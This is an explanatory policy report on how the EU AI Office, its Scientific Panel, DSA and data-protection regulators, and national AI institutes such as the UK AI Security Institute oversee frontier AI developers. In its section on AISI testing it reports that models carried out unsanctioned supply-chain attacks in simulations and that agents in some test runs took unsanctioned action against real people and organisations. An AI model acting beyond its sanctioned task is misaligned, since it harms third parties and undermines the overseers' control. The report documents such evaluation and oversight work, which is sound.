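The budget is modest, though. If the six lots were equal and all ran for three years, each would get about €500,000 a year. That would pay for a few specialists, while developers release new frontier models every few months.

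The AI Office also has a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. The European Commission announced on 31 July, some 19 months after applications closed in December 2024, that he would support its scientific work on GPAI models, including testing and evaluation. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel had urged the Commission to look beyond its own officials, as it eventually did. They argued that the adviser would strongly influence hiring and that a weak appointment would put off other scientists.

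### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel is the Office's largest source of outside advice. Its 60 independent experts serve for two years and can be reappointed. The Commission called for applications in June 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), and named the members on 1 June 2026. The duties for GPAI models therefore applied for ten months before anyone could issue a qualified alert.

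The panel advises the AI Office on which models to classify as having systemic risk and helps it develop tests. National authorities can also ask the panel for help, and the Commission can appoint individual panel members to evaluate a model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members, and the European Commission chose to appoint the maximum. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries should have one to three members, provided it has qualified applicants. The Commission also had to aim for gender balance.

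According to the European Commission's list of members, all 27 EU countries have at least one member, as do Norway and Iceland, but Liechtenstein has none. Eleven members come from elsewhere, one fewer than the rules allow: two each from Canada, the UK and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

Most of the panel's members are academics. The others work for independent research groups, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and people who test frontier models professionally, such as Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. Members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, and the Commission makes the formal appointments. Ó hÉigeartaigh has long studied catastrophic risks at Cambridge.

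#### Conflicts of interest

During their term, members may not work for a provider of AI models or systems, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant interests of close family members. The secretariat publishes the declarations and the members' CVs, and the Commission can dismiss members who break the rules.

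The conditions for panel members are looser in one respect than those for outside evaluators. The ban on panel members' ties to providers covers only their term of office, although they may have to declare earlier ties. For outside evaluators, earlier contracts with providers also count.

The rules also leave the Commission to decide whether a member's independence is affected when their organisation tests models for developers. Excluding everyone with such ties would be hard, because many of the people who know frontier models best learned about them by working with the companies.

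Ties to the AI Office get less attention. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, sits on the panel while FAR.AI works for the Office under contract. The list of members updated on 5 November also includes Abate, the Office's scientific adviser. Neither tie breaks the ban on working for providers. But members must not take instructions from anyone, and Abate could vote on an alert to the office he advises.

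#### The October meeting

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the monitorability of models and recursive self-improvement. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading its written reasoning. Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.

All three subjects bear on verification. If a model's written reasoning stops reflecting what the model does, even an honest developer may not know what to report. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its further questions four weeks after the meeting, but there is no public evidence that the panel prompted those questions.

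### From suspicion to qualified alert

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert. Suppose that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP turns out to be as good at hacking as much larger ones. The procedure would run as follows:

1. Some members suspect that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk class. They can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office.
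2. They set out the facts and their reasons, with contact details for the developer. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing to gather evidence.
3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, so 31 of the 60 must support it.
4. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure channel. It can later correct or withdraw it.
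5. The Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. The period starts only when the alert is complete, and a request for more information makes the alert incomplete again.
6. If the Office decides not to use its powers, it closes the alert. If it decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, in which the member states are represented. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors to advise the Commission.
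7. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, require the developer to reduce the risk or designate the model as having systemic risk.

The Commission can do most of this without an alert. But an alert forces a decision within a short time and lets the Office evaluate a model without first showing that the developer's answers were insufficient. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses a panel request for information, but not when it closes an alert.

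No qualified alert is publicly known so far. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions the October meeting but no alert. That does not quite rule one out, because the regulation does not list alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish.

Members also have little reason to do the work. They are paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested, and only if they are the rapporteur or a contributor, so any alert they prepare on their own initiative is unpaid.

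#### How the panel gets information

The panel cannot question a developer directly. A rapporteur with an assigned task must first get the support of at least a third of the members (20 people). The rapporteur must then show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task requires.

The AI Office has two weeks to assess the request, including the risk to trade secrets. If it agrees, the Commission sends the developer a request for information under Article 91. Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three people, may see the reply, and only for a limited time. They must first promise to use it only for the stated purpose and explain how they will keep it confidential. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

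This caution is reasonable because details of a frontier model's safeguards could help someone get around them. But it could leave 57 members voting on an alert without having seen the key evidence. Although the panel is independent of developers, it relies on the body it advises for confidential information, because the Commission appoints the rapporteur and the AI Office must approve the request.

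### Is a small office enough?

Touzet thinks the AI Office can make up for its size by concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggests starting with cyber risks, but not neglecting biological risks or loss of control just because they haven't caused a visible disaster. SaferAI has a stake in this debate as a partner in the CBRN contract, but staffing figures partly support her view. The Office sent its August questions on safety to about 10 developers, and its AI Safety unit has 38 people, or almost four per developer, though the staff also have to develop tests and follow the rest of the field.

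The outside evaluations that the Code of Practice requires also help the Office check developers' claims. The Office can check whether the evaluators had enough time, access and independence, which takes far less work than repeating every test. Its August guidance on external evaluation fits this approach.

Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, warns in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* against assigning all the enforcement staff to cybersecurity and loss of control. She wants the Commission to look at the full range of risks rather than follow the headlines. The Office also needs staff for its new work on developers' own products, such as chatbots.

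*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the AI Office must be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities in-house, without relying on developers' statements. Its main example is ENISA, which spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. CEPS was writing in June, before the Commission could demand access for an evaluation. The Commission now has that power, which addresses part of the complaint, but access is of little use without people who know what to test.

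Contractors offer a middle way that CEPS does not discuss. FAR.AI's tests, for example, would be independent of the developer, though not run by the Office's own staff. But the Office needs enough expertise to judge its contractors' work and notice what they have missed. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, said in Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (2025) that national authorities similarly need "real experts" to understand what companies tell them.

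Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the Office's own staff, and independence rules shrink it further. In an urgent case, the Office might have to choose between an evaluator who knows the model well and one who has never worked for its developer.

CEPS is right that the Office needs a core of its own testers, but the Office does not need to match the developers' teams. A few dozen specialists with good contractors could plausibly check the most important claims about a handful of models each year. However, testing a finished model would not reveal an incident that its developer had failed to notice or report.

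## Which other regulators can act against an AI developer?

A developer can satisfy the AI Office and still face action from three other groups of regulators. Commission officials outside the AI Office enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, against the largest services, which now include ChatGPT. Data-protection authorities can intervene over the personal data a developer uses to train or run a model. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI products, but few of frontier developers' own products.

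### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The DSA dates from 2022 and governs how online services deal with illegal content and other risks to their users. National regulators supervise most services. The Commission supervises the "very large" ones, with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, double the maximum percentage for GPAI models under the AI Act.

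On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot in that class. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). This is about three and a half times the threshold. The company has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, lists the main ones. A very large service must:

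- assess and reduce the systemic risks it creates;
- undergo an independent audit every year;
- open internal data to vetted researchers;
- offer at least one way of recommending content that does not rely on profiling;
- publish a repository of the advertisements it runs;
- report on its content moderation twice a year.

Researcher access may prove the most useful, because the AI Act gives outside academics no comparable right. Vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's countermeasures work. Others, including non-profits, can claim data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The audits are a weaker check because OpenAI chooses its own auditor.

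#### Does the designation cover conversations?

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Many conversations involve no search, so the DSA may not cover them. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which draws on reporting by Politico, gives the example of an election, where the DSA should cover a request to name the local candidates but perhaps not a conversation about whom to vote for.

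The Commission could have classified ChatGPT as a platform instead. Platforms are generally not liable for what their users post, so OpenAI might then have argued that it merely hosts the text its own model writes.

Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, fears that the search engine label leaves out emotional dependency and manipulative or addictive design. The Commission has taken a narrow approach before, designating Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging. But the DSA also requires a search engine's provider to assess its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one. The Commission has also said it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable".

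The broader reading makes more practical sense because a user can switch between search and conversation within one chat, but the Commission has not yet applied it. According to the Science Media Center's *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026), legal researcher Tobias Mast considers the designation defensible but expects its effect to depend on how the Commission carries it out.

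The label could also bring ChatGPT closer to regulation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital companies. That law covers search engines but does not list generative AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it might one day apply to OpenAI, though the company would have to meet a stricter test. Search Engine Journal reports that under a Commission decision of July 2026, chatbots with search functions can qualify for access to Google's search data, so the law may help OpenAI in the meantime.

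### The Grok investigation

The Commission had used the DSA against generative AI before it designated ChatGPT. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X over its built-in chatbot, Grok, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security. The Commission is mainly examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of offering Grok's features in the EU.

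The Commission could act because X itself is a very large platform. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, concluded in its spring *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) that the DSA "captures AI harms on platforms, but misses standalone chatbots". The ChatGPT designation has since narrowed that gap, but only for chatbots that search the web and have enough users. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for legal scholarship, accepts that the DSA fits generative AI poorly but favours applying it to standalone chatbots.

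The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, welcomed the Commission's Grok investigation in February and called for coordinated action on chatbots, according to MLex's *Co-ordinated action needed on AI chatbot risks, EU digital regulators say* (2026).

DSA cases can be slow. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, mainly for breaking transparency rules, two years after opening that investigation. Regulators can now also act against sexual images under the AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. The AI Office, not a national authority, would enforce this ban against Grok.

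### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) both require companies to assess "systemic risk", but they use the term differently. The AI Act covers risks from the capabilities of the most advanced models, while the DSA covers risks from the design and use of a service, including illegal content and harm to minors, mental well-being, elections and public security. A model that could help build a biological weapon is mainly a matter for the AI Act, while a chatbot that worsens a teenager's eating disorder fits the DSA better. Manipulation and threats to fundamental rights can fall under both.

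Lena-Maria Böswald of interface, a Berlin technology policy think tank, argued before the designation that the DSA could widen OpenAI's existing duties to manage risk. She also expected the decision to shape what regulators demand of every large generative AI system in the EU, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*. The two lists of risks support her point about OpenAI's duties. The decision's effect on other systems depends on how many other chatbots reach 45 million users and meet the definition of a search engine.

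Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Politico that the AI Act guidance focuses more on "so-called existential risks" than on fundamental rights. The Commission does list threats to fundamental rights among the AI Act's systemic risks, so the difference is one of emphasis. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) make a broader criticism in a draft paper, arguing that both laws define systemic risk narrowly or ambiguously and sometimes reduce it to particular capabilities of frontier models.

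The AI Act gives little guidance on how the two assessments fit together. Recital 118, in its preamble, suggests that a model built into a very large platform or search engine should be presumed to meet the AI Act's risk duties if the company follows the DSA's. The presumption does not apply if the model poses significant risks that the DSA does not cover. OpenAI might therefore reuse its DSA work for election risks, but probably could not for loss of control.

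On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate personal relationships if they are likely to create emotional dependency, as Zarkos explains in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to approve the Act.

### Data-protection authorities

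The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost any use of personal data. Training data for language models usually contains a lot of it, including names, biographies and social media posts, and users add more in their conversations. A developer needs a legal basis for using this data and must tell people how it uses their data.

Each EU country has an independent data-protection authority that can investigate a company, order it to stop using data or delete it, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers apply whether or not a model is on the market, so the authority can step in during training, when the AI Office's powers are in doubt.

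When a company operates across borders, the data protection authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads the case. For OpenAI, Meta and X, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, issues common guidance and settles disputes between national authorities.

The Board adopted its main opinion on AI models in December 2024, at Ireland's request. It accepted that developers can sometimes train on personal data without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". The developer must identify a lawful interest and show that it needs the data to pursue that interest and that people's rights do not outweigh the interest. The Board also said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority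 can order it to delete some or all of the data or, in the most serious cases, the model.

#### Italy and OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

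In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, failed to inform people properly, failed to report a data breach and lacked proper age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, and challenged it in court. That challenge makes the fine an uncertain precedent, but the temporary ban had led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month.

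#### Ireland, X and Meta

In August 2024 the Irish authority went to the High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and made the commitment permanent in September. The case ended without a fine or a ruling on whether the training had been lawful. The authority opened a formal inquiry into that question in April 2025.

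In June 2024, Meta paused plans to train AI on adults' public posts at the request of the Irish data protection authority. It went ahead in May 2025, after changing its notices and its objection form. A German consumer organisation tried to stop it, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an injunction on 23 May. The court's preliminary view was that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training, which supports developers on the point that matters most to them. However, the ruling came in urgent proceedings, so it does not settle the law.

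In all three cases the authorities got their quickest results by threatening to interrupt a product or a training run. The GDPR lets them examine whether a developer had the right to use someone's posts, but it gives them little power over a model's ability to write malware.

### National market surveillance authorities

Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities check AI systems in their own countries, including those used in hiring, lending and education. They can demand documents and order a company to correct or withdraw a product. The AI Office supervises most of a frontier developer's own products, so national authorities affect the developer mostly through its customers. If an authority orders the withdrawal of a bank's credit-scoring tool, the developer of the underlying model loses business, but the authority has to ask the Commission to act on the model itself.

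Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the deadline. Denmark passed its law in time. Italy followed in September 2025 and gave the main supervisory role to its national cybersecurity agency. Spain had set up a specialised AI agency before the AI Act became law. These national bodies also need money and staff, and they compete with the AI Office for scarce experts.

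The delay to the high-risk rules gives governments until December 2027 to prepare to enforce them, which is the largest part of the work. The authorities can already enforce the bans and the transparency rules. Member states must also set up regulatory sandboxes by 2 August 2027, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

The European Data Protection Supervisor does the equivalent job for the EU's own institutions. If the Commission used a chatbot to screen job applicants, the Supervisor could investigate and fine the Commission. Fines for banned practices can reach €1.5 million. The Supervisor has no general power over the company that made the chatbot.

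### Who acts when a chatbot gives dangerous help?

In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy in Finland stabbed three female classmates. He reportedly used ChatGPT to write a manifesto and discuss his strategy (Kaun 2026, *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*). Suppose a similar attack took place in Finland in 2027, when OpenAI's new DSA duties will apply.

The AI Office would be responsible for the model. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a person's health that an AI system causes, even indirectly, so OpenAI might have to report the attack. The Office could ask how the company had tested its safeguards. But one stabbing is too small in scale to count as systemic risk under the Act, and a fine would probably require evidence of a wider failure. Kaun cites what might be such evidence, tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign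 group, in which eight of ten popular chatbots would help a teenager plan a violent attack.

The AI Office would also supervise ChatGPT as a product, but it would have little to enforce here under the AI Act. The Act bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of a user's age, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. A chatbot that answers a teenager's own questions about an attack may break none of these rules.

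The DSA looks more promising. The Commission, working with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, could examine whether OpenAI had assessed and reduced the risks to minors and public security. OpenAI could reply that the boy was using the chat function, not search, and the case would then depend on whether the chat function is a "related system".

The Irish Data Protection Commission would lead on personal data. It could examine age checks and how OpenAI handled the boy's conversations, but not whether the advice was dangerous. The Finnish data protection authority could receive a complaint and, in an urgent case, order temporary measures in Finland for up to three months.

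Finland's regulators would have a larger role if the boy had used an app from an unrelated Finnish company that had built it on an OpenAI model:

| | ChatGPT | The Finnish company's app |
|---|---|---|
| Model | AI Office | AI Office |
| Product, under the AI Act | AI Office | Finnish market surveillance authority |
| Online service, under the DSA | Commission, with the Irish regulator | Finnish regulator, if the DSA covers the app at all |
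| Personal data | Irish authority leads | Finnish authority |

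## What do national governments and their AI institutes do?

National governments have little direct power over frontier models, because the AI Act gives that power to the Commission. They advise the Commission through the AI Board, where every member state has a seat. Some have also set up AI institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, usually without power to regulate. The UK's institute regularly tests frontier models before their release. France's brings together four bodies with testing experience, and Germany's started work only in August 2026.

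### The AI Board

The AI Board has one representative from each of the 27 member states. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part as observers, and the AI Office serves as the secretariat, according to the European Commission.

The Board advises on guidelines and on drafts of delegated and implementing acts, the detailed rules that the Commission adopts under the AI Act. It also helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. It cannot investigate or fine a developer, or stop the Commission from doing so. Governments vote on implementing acts in a separate committee.

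On 1 August 2025, the Board and the Commission confirmed that the Code of Practice was an adequate way to show compliance. This was the Board's most important contribution for frontier developers. Signatories therefore know that both national governments and the Commission accept the Code.

The AI Board held its tenth meeting in Brussels on 18 November 2026. Members discussed new AI capabilities, recent incidents and the automation of AI research, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Governments also compared their experience with regulatory sandboxes and banned practices. Ireland chaired the meeting because it held the Council presidency. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, identifies Jean Carberry as the chair.

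That system is about to end. At the meeting, the Board endorsed rules under which members will elect a chair for two years, and it expects to use them from its next meeting, in early March. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*, reported a year earlier that governments had failed to agree on how to approach the change. An elected chair might be able to follow an enforcement case from start to finish, which a chair who leaves after six months can hardly do, although the Board's role will remain advisory.

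### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The government later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). It tests AI models, tells the developers what it finds and advises the government. It does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains.

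The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. Several of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Mint's *AI oversight* calls Britain's AI institute the best-funded agency of its kind in the world and puts its US counterpart's budget at $10 million a year. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

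#### Why companies let it in

AISI has no legal right to see a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers, which often give it access before release. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

In return, AISI's testers look for ways around a model's safeguards, and the developer can fix any weaknesses before criminals find them. The institute can also draw on the government's security expertise. Its former interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

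AISI's lack of regulatory power also helps, because a company can show it an unfinished model without handing evidence to a body that might fine the company. The government has so far not made the institute a regulator. When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems where they are used, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

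#### What its tests look like

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, shows how much work a serious test can take. The testers first gave Anthropic's model "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

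Such challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to combine many. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

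AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but not whether it could break into a well-defended one. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

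A month later AISI tested a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The first result is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. The "Cooling Tower" result is stronger evidence because no model had completed it before.

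These tests are expensive. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. In July the institute warned that cheaper tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The AI Office has this problem too, since its contractors have modest budgets.

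The AI Security Institute (AISI) also examines what models do without being told to. It reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the intended target relies on. The testing itself carries risk. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test in July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

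AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. In July it found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

#### When access stopped

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners.

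According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had still tested GPT-6 Astra before release, although Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 within the United States.

The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. He accepted that a country dependent on someone else's technology cannot be sure of keeping its access, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports.

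### France's INESIA

The French government inaugurated INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, on 31 January 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works under the prime minister, leads it, according to InDiplomacy. Four existing bodies take part:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the national institute for research in digital science;
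- PEReN, a government team of data scientists who support the regulators of digital platforms;
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing.

*Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025), a government brochure, calls INESIA a first in Europe. The British institute is more than a year older, so the claim is true only if "Europe" means the EU.

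INESIA can draw on LNE's testing skills. LNE had worked on measuring AI for over 15 years and had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of language, image-processing and robotics systems (LNE, 2025). But it did this work before INESIA existed, and much of it has little to do with frontier risks. Measuring how often a robot fails at a set task is quite different from testing a model for hidden intentions. The evaluations also do not show that INESIA gets access to frontier models before release, as AISI does.

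### Germany's new institute

On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an AI institute, more than two years after the country backed the idea at a summit in Seoul. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger wanted top experts who could quickly test new models and advise the government, and cited the British institute as an example, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*.

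The institute, called AISI Deutschland, started work in Berlin in August. For now it consists of staff and skills borrowed from two agencies. The BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency, covers "security", meaning attacks and misuse. The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, covers "safety". dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* explains safety with the examples of a self-driving car that detects an obstacle too late and a medical AI that misses a tumour, which are ordinary product faults rather than loss of control.

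*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the government describes the institute as purely non-regulatory, although both of its parent agencies are regulators. The Bundesnetzagentur is also Germany's central authority for the AI Act, and it can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model. A developer might fear that anything it shows the institute in confidence could be used in an enforcement case. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing that identifies a developer.

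One proposal is to turn Germany's AISI into a state-owned company, which could pay staff more than the civil service does if parliament allowed it. Proposals for its annual budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million, roughly the British level. On 27 October the government still had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

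For now, the institute is mostly a plan with a small team. Its staff have begun talking to their French and British counterparts and to the AI Office. The BSI looked into the July break-in at Hugging Face but had not run its own tests on Mythos by late October, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*.

Member states have reasonable grounds for setting up their own institutes even though the AI Office exists, because national security remains their responsibility and the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market as a whole. A German institute, for instance, could study threats to German power stations, as well as specialised biological models that may not count as general-purpose.

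Spain's AI agency supervises AI products and is not an institute of this kind. Neither Spain nor the Netherlands has its own seat in the international network of institutes.

### The international network

The institutes formed a network in November 2024. According to the AI Security Institute (2026), it has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU, and France is also a separate member. Germany is not yet on the list.

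In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains that the new name reflects a focus on the science of testing, and that the UK became coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", but governments with very different views on regulation can work together on measurement.

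The network's members agree on methods and sometimes test models together, but the network cannot approve a model or demand access to one. In a joint exercise in 2025, members tried out methods for testing whether AI agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyberattacks. They met again in Seoul in July 2026 and published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), a best-practice guide that covers how to set an evaluation's aims and choose suitable tests.

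Shared methods could save developers from running a different test for every government. They also give the AI Office a way to influence standards beyond the EU, though the US is competing for that influence. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American member, wrote in February that the emerging consensus reflected much of its own work and that it would keep advocating for US interests.

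The AI Office is unusual in this network because it can fine the companies that other members depend on for voluntary access. Pralle and colleagues' worry about the Bundesnetzagentur applies here too. Members can safely discuss methods with the AI Office, but an institute that passed on a developer's confidential results might not get access to that developer's next model.

### Where governments stand

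**France and Germany** want to regulate foreign models and build up their own developers, and these aims sometimes conflict. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, although France had earlier pushed for rules. By then, France had Mistral AI, founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The final Act still kept binding duties for foundation model developers.

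Both governments have committed money to their industrial aims. France invested €1.1 billion in the 2023–2025 phase of its AI strategy, mainly to spread the technology through the economy, according to an audit published by Vie publique. Germany plans to spend up to €250 million on secure and "sovereign" AI platform services. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) reports that the two countries announced a partnership on AI security and development in July 2026. A strict approach to safety could help their companies if it mainly burdened larger American rivals, but Mistral has to comply with the same Act.

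**Ireland** hosts the European headquarters of many American technology companies, so it has jobs and tax revenue at stake, as well as a large share of the regulatory work. The government split national enforcement of the AI Act among existing regulators and designed a new AI Office of Ireland to coordinate them. Unlike the Commission's AI Office, it has no powers over GPAI models, and testing them is not its purpose.

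Ireland has more influence in the second half of 2026 because it holds the Council presidency. Irish ministers and officials chair the AI Board and most negotiations between governments on new laws. During the presidency, Dublin also hosted an international AI summit, where Virkkunen opened the EU's AI Innovation Month, according to the European Commission.

**Switzerland** is outside the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act. In February 2025 its government chose to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to adapt existing laws sector by sector. It has also offered to host the next global AI summit, in Geneva in 2027, which would let it influence the agenda without regulating frontier developers itself.

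### The British and EU approaches compared

AISI's technical staff outnumber the AI Office's whole AI Safety unit by more than two to one, and the institute has spent three years building its own tests. It often sees a model before release, when the developer can still delay the launch or strengthen the safeguards. The Commission's right to test a model at that stage is uncertain.

AISI cannot make a company act on its findings, and events in September showed how easily it can lose access. The EU has stronger powers on paper. A developer that refused to let the AI Office evaluate a model on the EU market would risk a fine. A request from the White House would not cancel the duty to allow the evaluation, but it would leave the company facing conflicting demands from the US and the EU.

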